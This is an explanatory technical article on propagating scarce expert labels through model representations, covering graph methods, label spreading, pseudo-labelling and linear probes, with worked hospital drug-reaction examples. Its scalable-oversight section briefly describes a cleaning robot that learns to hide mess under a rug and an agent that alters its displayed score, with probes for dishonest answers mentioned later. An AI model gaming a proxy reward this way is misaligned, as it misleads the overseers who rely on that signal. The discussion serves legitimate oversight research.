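# Extending a small set of expert judgments through model features

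## What does it mean to extend a few expert judgments to many cases?

Developers train and test many AI systems on cases that a qualified person has judged one at a time. For example, a physician reads a hospital note and decides whether a drug made the patient ill, a senior lawyer decides whether an email is privileged, or a taxonomist identifies a beetle. Each of these judgments is an *expert label*. Most cases never get one, because few people can give them and there are thousands or millions of cases. Several families of methods try to extend the existing labels to the unjudged cases, using what a trained model has already learned about which cases are alike and in what respects.

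### What an expert label costs

*Using large language models to enhance clinically-driven missing data recovery algorithms* (Lotspeich, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a chart review at a North Carolina hospital system, where four trained reviewers checked ten health measures for each of 100 patients against the original charts. The work took 100 hours over six months, and the other 900 patients in the study went unreviewed. The clinical experts in *MythTriage* (2025) needed only about three minutes to check a video for eight myths about opioid addiction, but checking all 164,000 videos in the collection would take one person about 8,200 hours, or four years of full-time work. Recruiters now advertise 400 dollars an hour for attorneys to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, a document that takes three minutes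 to judge costs 20 dollars.

Experts can miss things when they are hurried. Researchers who search patient records for medical harm often stop at 20 minutes per record, and the reporting guidance *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* warns that longer reading often turns up more events. Expert labels can therefore be wrong, and Lotspeich and colleagues call their own reviewers' findings an "alloyed" gold standard. Expert labels still serve as the reference because there is usually nothing better to compare them with.

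### Seed set, pool, representation, rule

A hypothetical hospital has 10,000 notes, 500 of which record a drug reaction. Nobody knows which 500, and a drug safety specialist has time to label 300 notes.

The 300 notes she labels are the *seed set*, and the 9,700 she does not read are the *pool*. A language model turns every note into a *representation*, a list of numbers that encodes the note. These numbers may be activations, which the model computes while producing its output, or an embedding, a summary built for comparing texts. A rule then uses the seed labels and the representations to assign a label to each note in the pool. Applying the rule is *propagation*, and the result is a *propagated label*, a label on a note that no specialist has read.

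The simplest rule copies the label of the most similar seed note. Another approach is to train a *probe*, a small and usually linear classifier that predicts the label from the representation. Because the individual numbers in a representation rarely mean anything to a reader, some methods first pass it through a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that learns without labels to rewrite each representation as a few active features out of many. People can often tell what a feature stands for. Instead of judging a note, the specialist could judge an *explanation*, a record of which inputs or features drove the model's output on one note, and her verdict would apply to all the notes with similar explanations. She might also let an algorithm choose which notes she reads next, which is called *active learning*.

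If she draws her 300 notes at random, she should expect about 15 reactions among them, though anything from 8 to 22 would be normal. She has only those 15 positive examples to help her find the other 485 or so. Accuracy is a poor measure when reactions are this rare, since a rule that marked no notes would be right on 95% of the pool. *Recall* and *precision* are more useful. Recall is the share of true reactions that the rule marks. Precision is the share of marked notes that record a reaction. A rule that marks 600 pool notes, 400 of them correctly, has a recall of 82% (400 of 485) and a precision of 67% (400 of 600).

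The task can be harder on real hospital wards. In *Development of a text mining algorithm for identifying adverse drug reactions*, a Dutch study of 45 hospital patients, only 326 of about 35,000 notes (under 1%) described a possible drug reaction. Manual review found 318 of them, and software found the other eight, which the reviewers had missed.

An existing filter can make experts much more likely to find relevant cases among those they review. Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction-related hospitalizations*, used diagnosis codes to narrow some 23,500 admissions at four Swiss hospitals before reviewers opened any charts. The reviewers confirmed 200 cases after screening 814 charts, at a median of one minute each. But such a filter exists only where someone has already coded the property, and it misses whatever the coders missed.

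### Three assumptions

A rule can fill in a missing label only if it assumes some connection between where a note lies in the space of representations and what the specialist would say about it. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020), a survey of methods that learn from labelled and unlabelled cases together, argues more generally that nobody could generalise from a finite set of examples to unseen ones without assumptions about the structure of the data. The rules discussed here each rest on one or more of three such assumptions.

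**Notes with similar representations should get the same label.** Textbooks call this assumption smoothness, and it justifies copying a label from a neighbour or spreading labels across a graph of similarities. It fails when similarity in the model's representations doesn't match the expert's view of which notes are alike. "Developed a rash on amoxicillin" and "no rash on amoxicillin" share nearly all their words and their whole topic, so a model that encodes mostly topic will give them similar representations.

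**Cases form groups with one label each.** Under this cluster assumption, the groups are dense, the regions between them are sparse, and the boundary between reaction and no reaction runs through the sparse regions. One expert label could then apply to a whole group. Hospital notes do form groups, but they may group by ward, template or the habits of whoever typed them, and a group of geriatric discharge letters will include cases with and without a reaction. Many surveys add a "manifold" assumption, that the data lie near a surface of few dimensions and distance is measured along that surface. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a review of the theory, treats this as essentially the same as the cluster assumption if a cluster is defined as a set of points close together on the surface.

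**The property lies along a direction.** Two notes may differ in almost everything else, such as patient, ward, drug and length, and still both record a reaction. The assumption is that there is a fixed list of weights *w*, called a *feature direction*, for which the weighted sum *w·h* is high for notes that record a reaction and low for the rest, where *h* is the note's representation. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, where subtracting "man" from "woman" gives roughly the same difference as subtracting "king" from "queen".

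*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence on whether features are directions, which is mixed. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude of cities. They have also found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so the strong claim that every feature is a direction is false. The weak claim that some features are directions is safe, but a hospital can't conclude from it that a model has a direction for drug reactions.

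Two cases in the survey bear directly on expert labels. Linear probes on a model of the board game Othello scored only 62–75% when researchers asked for black stones against white. Changing only the definition of the property, to the current player's stones against the opponent's, raised the score to 99%. In another study, two language models had a direction for pairs that often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but no detectable one for rarer pairs, such as company and chief executive. Much of what specialists know is similarly rare in text, so finding a direction for "sentiment" is weak evidence that one exists for "probable drug-induced liver injury".

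*A Survey on Deep Semi-supervised Learning* (2021) notes that when the assumptions fail, adding unlabelled data may lower accuracy below what the labelled cases alone would have given. The unlabelled cases can't show whether the assumptions hold. Clumps can be visible in 9,700 unlabelled notes, but only further expert labels can show whether they line up with drug reactions.

### Scalable oversight in its first sense

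In AI safety, the problem goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which called it *scalable oversight*. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot whose real objective is how satisfied the user would be after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can spend a few hours on every training example, so the designers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible. These signals diverge from the real objective, and a robot trained on them may learn to hide the mess under the rug.

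Amodei and colleagues mostly discuss *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In the semi-supervised version, it sees the reward on only a small fraction of its episodes (an episode is one complete attempt at the task), but it is still evaluated on the reward from all of them. The visible episodes may be a random subset. In the variant they found most interesting, the agent can ask to see the reward on whichever episodes would teach it most, which is called active learning. The challenge is for the agent to also learn from the episodes whose reward it can't see, so that it learns almost as fast as if it saw every reward. If it ignored those episodes, it would learn slowly.

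The first method on their list trains a model to predict the reward, then uses its predictions on the unrewarded episodes, allowing for their greater uncertainty. This is propagation, with the rewarded episodes as the seed set and the unrewarded ones as the pool. They proposed starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and showing the reward on a random 10% of episodes. Atari games would come next, where an agent could learn from a few direct rewards that the on-screen score stands in for the reward, and then rely on that score. They also suggested a harder variant in which the agent can change the displayed score without changing the real one. A year later Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions,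 though the people giving the feedback were not experts.

The 2016 paper also listed *distant supervision*, in which people supply facts about the whole collection, or rules that each produce many rough labels, instead of judging single cases. The North Carolina hospital did something similar. Its clinicians wrote 20 search terms for diagnoses that could substitute for a missing measurement, and software applied the list to all 1,000 patients.

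The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since changed. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The experimental design it recommends, "sandwiching", almost reverses the expert's role. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model with more knowledge than they have, without any expert help, and experts only grade the outcome at the end. Proposals such as debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a human judge, also fit this later sense. Many papers now credit the later sense to the 2016 paper, including *The Oversight Game* (2025) and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026).

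The two problems call for different remedies. The drug-safety specialist can judge any note in the hospital as well as anyone can, but she doesn't have time to judge them all. A layperson couldn't check an advanced proof even with a year to do it. The older problem, the shortage of expert time, remains. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote both definitions and argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human overseers long before the output passes expert understanding. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code.

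### Labels to train on, or a number to report

People extend expert labels for two purposes that are easily confused. The hospital may want a label on every note, to train a classifier or to find the patients concerned. Or it may want a single number, such as the share of notes that record a reaction or the error rate of a system it already runs.

The rule described earlier marked 600 pool notes, 400 of them correctly. Its output might be quite useful as training material, since it adds 400 true examples to the specialist's 15, though it also adds 200 false ones. It is a poor way to count reactions. Adding the specialist's 15 to the 600 gives 615 reactions in 10,000 notes, or 6.2%, when the true figure is 5%, and a larger pool would not shrink the error. The 300 random labels alone give an unbiased but imprecise estimate, with a 95% interval from roughly 2.5% to 7.5%, and they leave 9,700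 notes unlabelled.

Comparisons between groups are even easier to distort. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, consider how much more common an enlarged heart is in chest X-rays of patients over 40 than in those of younger patients. If a model makes more mistakes in one age group than in the other, its labels distort the comparison, even when its overall accuracy is high.

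The remedy is to have experts label an *audit sample*, a set of cases drawn with known probabilities, and to use the errors found there to correct the estimate. Labels from active learning can serve this purpose only if someone has recorded each case's probability of selection. If the specialist reads only the notes on which the model was least sure, the share of reactions among them is a poor estimate of the share across the hospital. Ma and Candès address this by giving each case its own probability of expert review, which depends on the model's uncertainty about it, and weighting each reviewed case by the inverse of that probability.

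### The effective number of labels

The *effective number of labels* is a convenient measure of how much propagation helped. It is the number of direct expert labels that would have given the same result as the seed set plus propagation. If the hospital's classifier, trained on 300 expert labels and 9,700 propagated ones, does as well as a classifier trained on 1,200 expert labels, the effective number is 1,200, or four times the number of labels the experts provided.

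The two purposes need separate definitions. For prediction, the one Gao, Han and Liang (2026) give in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* carries over easily. They count the smallest number of real observations a conventional algorithm needs to predict at least as well as a language model with no task-specific training. On an American household survey, the model was worth about 20 observations for predicting hourly wages and about 600 for predicting home ownership. They stress that the figure depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. A weak algorithm makes the model look better, and if the algorithm never matches the model, the number is infinite.

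For estimation, the benefit can be measured by how many randomly chosen expert labels would give an equally precise estimate. In Ma and Candès's X-ray example, that number was nearly three times the number of labels collected. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that combining a few expert labels with many predicted ones reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction of about *R*², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions account for. Equivalently, *n* expert labels combined with predictions give about the same precision as *n*/(1 − *R*²) expert labels alone. The specialist's 300 labels would therefore be equivalent to about 600 with an *R*² of one half, and to about 900 with an *R*² of two thirds.

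The two versions can differ. The same 300 labels could count as 1,200 for training and 400 for estimating a rate. The number can also fall below the size of the seed set. If the propagated labels are so bad that the hospital's classifier is no better than one trained on 200 expert labels, the effective number is 200, and the hospital would have done better to train on its 300 expert labels alone.

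## How do labels spread from one case to similar cases?

Nearest-neighbour assignment gives a pool note the label of its most similar seed note, or the majority label among the few most similar seed notes. It does not use similarities among the pool notes themselves. Graph methods use these similarities to pass a label along a chain of notes, each closely resembling the next, so the label can reach a note that has little in common with the seed note it came from.

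### Weighted averages on a graph

In 2003, Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, described a version on which many later methods build. It has four steps:

1. Link similar cases, whether they belong to the seed set or the pool.
2. Weight each link by similarity. A common choice is *w*ᵢⱼ = exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the representations of the two cases, ‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖ is the distance between them, and σ sets how fast similarity fades with distance. Identical representations get a weight of 1 and distant ones a weight near 0.
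3. Fix the seed labels, at 1 for a drug reaction and 0 for none.
4. Give every other case the weighted average of its neighbours' values, and repeat until the values stop changing.

For example, four notes might form a chain, A–B–C–D, with links of weight 1. The specialist has marked A as a reaction (1) and D as no reaction (0). Under the averaging rule, B = (1 + C)/2 and C = (B + 0)/2, so B = 2/3 and C = 1/3. With a cut-off at one half, B gets the label "reaction" and C gets "no reaction".

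Now suppose B and D are the two amoxicillin notes described earlier, one with a rash and one without. Their representations are similar, which adds a misleading link of weight 2 between them. B's links now have a total weight of 4, so B = (1 + C + 2 × 0)/4, while C = B/2 as before. The solution is B = 2/7 and C = 1/7, so B flips to "no reaction" and C's value falls by more than half, although none of C's own links changed.

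For larger graphs, Zhu and colleagues give the solution in one formula, *f*ᵤ = (*D*ᵤᵤ − *W*ᵤᵤ)⁻¹ *W*ᵤₗ *f*ₗ. Here *f*ₗ lists the seed labels and *f*ᵤ the values for the pool. *W*ᵤᵤ holds the link weights within the pool, *W*ᵤₗ holds those between pool and seed set, and *D*ᵤᵤ is a diagonal matrix with the total link weight of each pool case. The solution is called *harmonic* because each pool value is the weighted average of its neighbors' values. B's value is also the probability that the first seed note reached by a random walk from B is positive, if the walk chooses each link with a probability proportional to its weight. After the misleading link appears, half of all steps from B lead to D.

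On real data, Zhu and colleagues found that a cut-off at one half tends to give far too many cases the same label. They attributed this to the graph, which often doesn't reflect the property of interest, and advised against fully trusting it. They instead rescaled the values so that the totals for each label match the expected share of positives. In the damaged chain, if half of the pool notes should be positive, rescaling makes B a reaction again, because B has two thirds of the pool's total positive value (2/7 out of 3/7) but only 5/11 of its total negative value. C stays negative.

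The expected share has to be estimated, though, and an estimate from the specialist's 300 labels could fall anywhere from about 2.5% to 7.5%. In a later experiment on newsgroup posts about four topics, the rescaled method did very well with one label per topic. The topics were about equal in size, so the estimated shares happened to be right. With 10 random labels, the estimates were poor and the results got worse.

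### Label spreading

That experiment comes from Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues, in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, published in 2004, which introduced *label spreading*. The method repeats the update F(t+1) = αSF(t) + (1 − α)Y, where t counts the repetitions. Apart from a constant factor, which doesn't affect which label wins, the result settles at

F = (I − αS)⁻¹ Y

- **Y** is a table with a row for each case and a column for each possible label. It has a 1 where the expert gave a case that label and 0 everywhere else, so the rows for pool cases contain only zeros.
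- **S** is the table of link weights after normalisation, S = D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2). W holds the original weights, with zeros on the diagonal so that no case reinforces itself. D is a diagonal matrix with each case's total link weight. The normalisation stops heavily linked cases from dominating.
- **α** is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a case's score depends on its neighbours and how much on its own initial label.
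- **I** is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- **F** holds the final scores. Each case gets the label with the highest score in its row.

The inverse in the formula equals the sum I + αS + α²S² + …, in which each term carries labels one link further than the term before. Each link therefore multiplies a label's strength by α. After ten links, a label keeps 90% of its strength if α = 0.99 and 0.1% if α = 0.5, not counting the further loss from being divided among many neighbours.

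Label spreading lets seed labels change, so a seed note's neighbours can override the specialist's label. This helps if she mislabelled the note, but does harm if the note records a true reaction and is surrounded by ordinary notes, which will be common when only 5% of notes record one. Zhu and colleagues assumed error-free seed labels, but suggested softening a doubtful label by attaching it to its case as one extra neighbour.

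Label spreading made fewer errors on 3,874 images of handwritten digits than nearest-neighbour assignment or a standard classifier trained only on the seed set. Its error rate was about 1% with 30 labels and a similarity measure that tolerated one-pixel shifts. Zhou and colleagues knew of no reliable way to choose a method's settings from so few labels, so they gave each competing method the settings that turned out best. A hospital can't do that, because it would need labels on the pool to know which settings are best.

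### Pseudo-labelling

*Pseudo-labelling*, or self-training, spreads labels without a graph. A developer trains a classifier on the seed set, runs it on the pool, adds its most confident predictions to the training data as if they were labels, and trains again. Makrehchi (2025), in *Reverse Supervision at Scale*, describes the idea behind it as a smooth boundary, meaning that small, realistic changes to a case shouldn't change its label.

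Zhu and colleagues show that as σ shrinks towards zero, graph propagation becomes self-training with a nearest-neighbour classifier. It repeatedly finds the unlabelled case closest to any labelled one, copies the label, and treats the newly labelled case as a seed. They expected this to work well only when the classes are extremely well separated, since every wrongly labelled case becomes a source of further copies.

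### Graphs built on foundation-model embeddings

Early experiments compared images pixel by pixel and documents by word counts. Recent ones use representations from models pretrained on huge collections of data. Van Betteray, Klees and colleagues (2026) followed a typical recipe in *Algebraic Multigrid Acceleration for Efficient Label Spreading*. They embedded each image with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, compressed the embedding to 20 numbers, and linked each image to its 20 nearest neighbours. They then spread 100 randomly chosen labels across collections of 50,000 to 280,000 images. Accuracy was highest with α close to 1, because the few labels had to reach images many links away. One collection had 200 classes, so at least half of them had no labelled example, and spreading could not assign any images to those classes.

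*Probabilistic Label Spreading* (Klees, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same graph but also tracks how much label evidence reaches each case. It spreads one annotation at a time. The annotated case receives one full label, and every other case receives a fraction of a label that depends on how well the graph connects the two. These amounts add up to a number of "virtual" labels for each case, and the share in each class is the case's estimated probability of belonging to that class.

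A note with 0.8 virtual labels for a reaction and 0.2 against gets an estimate of 80%, and so does a note with 40 for and 10 against. The standard Wilson interval, which Klees and colleagues use, runs from 13% to 99% for the first note and from 67% to 89% for the second. A hospital could use these intervals to see which propagated labels have almost no evidence behind them. But the interval treats a label borrowed from another note as if someone had examined this one, so a strong but misleading link would make it narrower and wrong. Klees and colleagues also offer an interval that allows for this bias, but calculating it requires knowing how fast the true probabilities change across the space, which nobody knows for a new task.

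They tested the method on six image collections with simulated annotators, who chose labels for each image at the frequencies treated as correct. Those frequencies came from real people's votes for two collections and from a trained classifier for the other four. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimated probabilities, in percentage points, when the number of annotations was 1% or 10% of the number of images. The last column shows the error when CLIP estimated the probabilities from the class names, without annotations. Errors are comparable only within a row.

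| Images | 1% | 10% | CLIP alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, 10 classes | 6.8 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 5.8 | 5.4 | 28.9 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 11.6 | 10.5 | 12.7 |
| Small photographs with human votes (CIFAR-10-H) | 12.8 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Street signs, by shape | 9.8 | 8.7 | 16.4 |

For familiar categories such as animals, using 1% of the annotations added nothing to what CLIP could already do. The results on digits are more encouraging for expert work. CLIP is bad at naming digits, but its embeddings group them well, so a few labels are enough to name the groups.

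The graph contributed little on real images. On the photographs with human votes, with 10% of annotations, averaging over the nearest annotated images had an error of 11.3, against 10.9 for the graph. The gap was larger on an artificial collection of 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents, where following the shape of the data matters most. With 10 annotations, averaging had an error of 32.4 and the graph had an error of 11.2. Most of the benefit on real images seems to come from the embedding, which already puts similar images close together. Spreading labels also becomes less useful as they accumulate, and once each image had several annotations of its own, it was better not to spread them.

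Klees and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the true probabilities as a collection grows, even if the number of annotations per case shrinks to zero, provided that the probabilities change gradually across the space. The proof requires the total number of annotations to grow as n^(1 − 1/(2(d+1))) log n, for n cases in d dimensions. In the 20 dimensions of their experiments, the number of annotations required per case rises until the collection passes about 10¹⁸ cases, so the result does not help a hospital budget for annotation.

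### From whole images to objects

*Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (Klees, Heller and Rottmann, October 2026) extends label propagation to object detection, where a label must give an object's class and location. It uses Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, to propose boxes in each image. It then builds a graph over the boxes, spreads labels across it, including a "background" label for false detections, and combines the result with the model's confidence.

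On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, they had human labels for 1% of the images and trained a new detector on propagated labels for the rest. It scored 40.5 in average precision, a measure that combines precision and recall at many confidence levels. The same detector scored 40.9 when trained on all the human labels. Labels from the pretrained model, Grounding DINO, gave 40.1 with the 1% used only to calibrate its confidence, so propagation added 0.4 points. Most of the apparent hundredfold reduction in human labels therefore came from the pretrained model.

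Results were much worse on street scenes. On KITTI, a driving collection, a detector trained on human labels scored 65.7. With 1% of images labelled, training on Grounding DINO's labels alone gave 21.7, and adding propagation lowered this to 10.9. At 10%, propagation was slightly ahead, at 32.6 against 31.4. Some of the gap to human labels comes from the habits of KITTI's original annotators. On a stricter and more complete set of annotations, detectors trained on propagated labels did better than those trained on the original labels.

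On COCO, the choice of representation mattered more than any of this. When the researchers built the graph from CLIP embeddings of the same boxes instead of Grounding DINO embeddings, the average precision of the propagated labels at a 1% budget fell from 44.4 to 29.4.

One can also adjust a representation to the task. Li, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Context-Aware Label Propagation*, add the class names to the graph as seed cases, alongside any labelled images. When they compare two unlabelled images, they give more weight to the dimensions along which the class names differ most. This is meant to keep a photograph's background from affecting the comparison when the task is to tell car models apart. The hospital could try the same with the phrases "the drug caused a reaction" and "the drug caused no reaction", if its model represents the two differently enough.

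### When do unlabelled cases help?

In the 1990s, Castelli and Cover worked out the ideal case, in which the pool shows exactly where two groups lie and only their names are missing. Singh, Nowak and Zhu explain in their 2008 paper *Unlabeled data* that learning then reduces to a simple test of which group is which, and the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of labels. If the groups are pure, one label is enough to name a group. If 80% of a group's notes record a reaction, a single random label gives the group the wrong name 20% of the time, a majority of five labels 6%, and a majority of 15 labels 0.4%. The other 20% of the group's notes remain mislabelled however many labels the expert adds.

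Usually the groups have to be found first. Singh and colleagues compare the width of the gap between groups with the typical spacing between cases. If the gap is wide, the labelled cases alone reveal it and the pool adds nothing. If the gap is narrower than the spacing of the pool cases, nobody can see it. The pool helps in between, where the gap shows up among all the cases but not among the labelled ones. (It can also help when groups overlap enough to make the overlap itself visible as a denser region.)

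That window can be narrow. The spacing between neighbouring cases shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d) for n cases in d dimensions. The hospital's 10,000 notes lie nearly six times closer together than its 300 labelled ones in two dimensions, but only about 16% closer in 20. Propagation on real embeddings therefore depends on the cases varying mainly along a few dimensions, or on a good embedding having already separated most of them into groups with wide gaps.

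Singh and colleagues designed their method to do about as well as any method without the pool could guarantee, even when the pool doesn't reveal the groups, so in their analysis the worst outcome is no gain. Ben-David (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, is more pessimistic. For simple classifiers on a line, such as a single cut-off, and a smooth spread of cases, even perfect knowledge of the pool can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than a constant factor, such as two. Many common methods also put the boundary where cases are sparsest, which can mislead when the data consist of two overlapping, single-peaked groups with one label each. The best boundary is where both groups are equally dense, and this is generally not the sparsest point unless the groups are mirror images.

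Cozman and Cohen showed in 2002 that unlabelled cases can make a classifier worse. They studied classifiers that model how the cases in each class are distributed. If the model has the wrong form, the unlabelled cases can pull it towards a description that fits the cases well but separates the labels badly. In the hospital example, a model with two groups might fit the 10,000 notes best by separating surgical wards from medical ones. The 9,700 unlabelled notes would outweigh the 300 labelled ones in the fit, and the specialist's labels would do little more than determine which group is called "reaction".

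## How many labels does a learned feature direction need?

Graph methods work badly when the notes that record a drug reaction are scattered among unrelated patients, wards and drugs. A feature direction can work even when those notes aren't neighbours, as long as it runs from ordinary notes towards reaction notes. Each note in the pool is scored by how far along the direction it lies. The number of expert labels needed varies widely, from slightly more than a few dozen for some properties to more than several hundred for others. For human preferences between chatbot replies, a probe trained on 500 labelled pairs can do only slightly better than chance.

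### Fitting a direction

The simplest method is to average the representations of the hospital's 15 reaction notes and subtract the average for the 285 ordinary notes in the seed set, which gives the direction *w* = μ₊ − μ₋. A new note with representation *h* gets the score *w·h*.

Subtracting averages can work poorly when some coordinates vary a lot for unrelated reasons. Suppose the two classes differ by 1 on average on one coordinate, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. On another coordinate they differ by 2, but the standard deviation is 10, perhaps because that coordinate varies with note length. Subtracting averages gives the second coordinate twice the weight of the first, so a random reaction note outscores a random ordinary note only 57% of the time. This percentage is the *AUC* (area under the curve), a standard measure of how well a score ranks cases. Guessing gives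 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

Fisher's method corrects for the variation by setting *w* = (*S* + λ*I*)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where *S* measures how notes vary within each class. In the example, a λ near zero gives the first coordinate 50 times the weight of the second and raises the AUC to 76%. A large λ gives nearly the same direction as the plain difference of averages, which is safer when there are too few notes to estimate *S*.

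Most probes use *regularised logistic regression*. It converts the score into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*w·h* + *b*))), and training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the seed labels as probable as possible while penalising large weights. The penalty matters because a representation often has about 4,000 numbers, so with only 300 notes some direction will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the specialist had assigned her labels at random. The penalty favours directions that leave a wide gap between the classes, which are more likely to work on new notes.

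A simplified case shows how the number of labels enters. Let each class be a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in each of *d* dimensions, with centres a distance *D* apart. If the hospital subtracts the averages of *n*₊ reaction notes and *n*₋ ordinary ones, the distance between the classes along the resulting direction, in standard deviations, is about

*D*² / √(*D*² + *d*(1/*n*₊ + 1/*n*₋))

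With *D* = 5, the true direction would rank nearly every pair of notes correctly. In 4,096 dimensions, the specialist's 15 reaction notes and 285 other notes give a distance of only 1.4 and an AUC of 84%. Finding 15 more reaction notes would raise the AUC to 91%. If the notes varied along only 100 dimensions, the original 300 labels would give an AUC of more than 99%.

### A handful of positive examples

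In the formula, most of the error comes from the rare class, but the common class contributes too. If the specialist kept only 15 ordinary notes, to match her 15 reaction notes, the AUC would fall from 84% to 77%. With 150 reaction notes, cutting the ordinary notes from 1,750 to 150 would lower the AUC by less than two points.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found the same pattern in real models. They trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers, using either equal numbers of positive and negative examples or a few positives with many negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUC by an average of 4.5 points for spam and 5.5 points for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, they added less than one point. These averages cover only the five types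 of probe that did best, and the extra negatives did not clearly help when the spam probes classified text messages instead of emails.

They also used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to write more spam from the real examples. Adding one invented email for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. At ten or twenty times the real number, the results got worse, probably because the invented emails resembled each other and the probes learned their style. The specialist could try to stretch her 15 reaction notes to the equivalent of 30 this way, but she would not have judged the invented notes, so any mistakes the model made about drug reactions would enter the training data unchecked.

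Spam is an easy test. Tyagi and Heimersheim also kept only emails that the model already classified correctly when prompted, because they wanted to test whether a probe could read out information the model already had. A hospital can't assume that its model contains the specialist's knowledge.

### From scores to labels

The hospital needs a cut-off to label the pool, and when positives are rare, a probe with a respectable AUC can still produce poor labels. The simplified probe has an AUC of 84%. With the cut-off halfway between the two classes, it marks about 2,580 of the 9,700 pool notes, but only 370 of those record a reaction, a precision of 14%. A stricter cut-off that wrongly marks 1% of ordinary notes would mark 88 reactions and 92 ordinary notes, and miss the other 397 reactions.

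Cut-offs also transfer poorly to new data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests using 450 prompts, many of which pair an alarming word with an innocent meaning ("How can I kill a Python process?"). On kinds of prompt left out of training, the probes' AUC was 88–93%, compared with 73% for a classifier that used only the text. On prompts from another collection, it was 67–84%, compared with 64% for the text classifier. A cut-off that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in the first collection caught only 19–34% in the second. At their default cut-off, the probes also flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. A drug-reaction probe could easily make the same kind of error and flag "no rash on amoxicillin" as a reaction.

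One way to avoid this problem is to fit a separate direction for each narrow group of cases. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) had ten small language models answer each of 200 factual questions 150 times. For each model and question, they used Fisher's method on some labelled answers to sort the rest into true and false. The results improved quickly up to about 30 labels and levelled off at 50 to 60. The main result, an F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of 90.7%, used labels on two thirds of the answers, or about 100.

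Even labeling 30 to 50 of every 150 answers reduces the number of labels only three- to fivefold, and each new question needs its own labels. The labels also came from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which agreed with human annotators on 88% of the 1,000 answers they checked.

### From 500 preference pairs to 50,000

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, used propagated labels to train language models and checked whether the models improved. Their labels are preferences. A person compares two responses to a prompt and picks the better one, and developers train chat models on many such pairs. The method has four steps:

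1. Run a language model on both responses in each of 500 labelled pairs, and save its activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) from three layers near the middle of the network.
2. Train a linear probe to tell preferred responses from rejected ones.
3. Score both responses in each of 50,000 unlabelled pairs, and mark the one with the higher score as preferred.
4. Train the model on these 50,000 propagated labels.

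The table shows how often the propagated labels matched the original ones in three preference datasets, where guessing would match 50% of the time. It also shows the results of two alternatives: asking the model which response is better, and fine-tuning the model as a classifier on the same 500 pairs.

| Model and method | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B, probe | 57.7 | 75.3 | 62.1 |
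| Qwen 3 0.6B, asked directly | 49.6 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, fine-tuned classifier | 56.5 | 85.5 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, probe | 61.5 | 79.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, asked directly | 48.7 | 66.7 | 54.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, probe | 58.2 | 77.7 | 62.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, asked directly | 51.2 | 85.0 | 63.4 |

The probe's advantage is clearest in small models, which carry some information about preferences in their activations but can't use it when asked. The advantage shrinks or reverses as models grow. On Nectar, Gemma's own judgments beat its probe, and Qwen 3 14B, the largest model tested, scored 90% when asked directly. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, no model's judgments were much better than chance.

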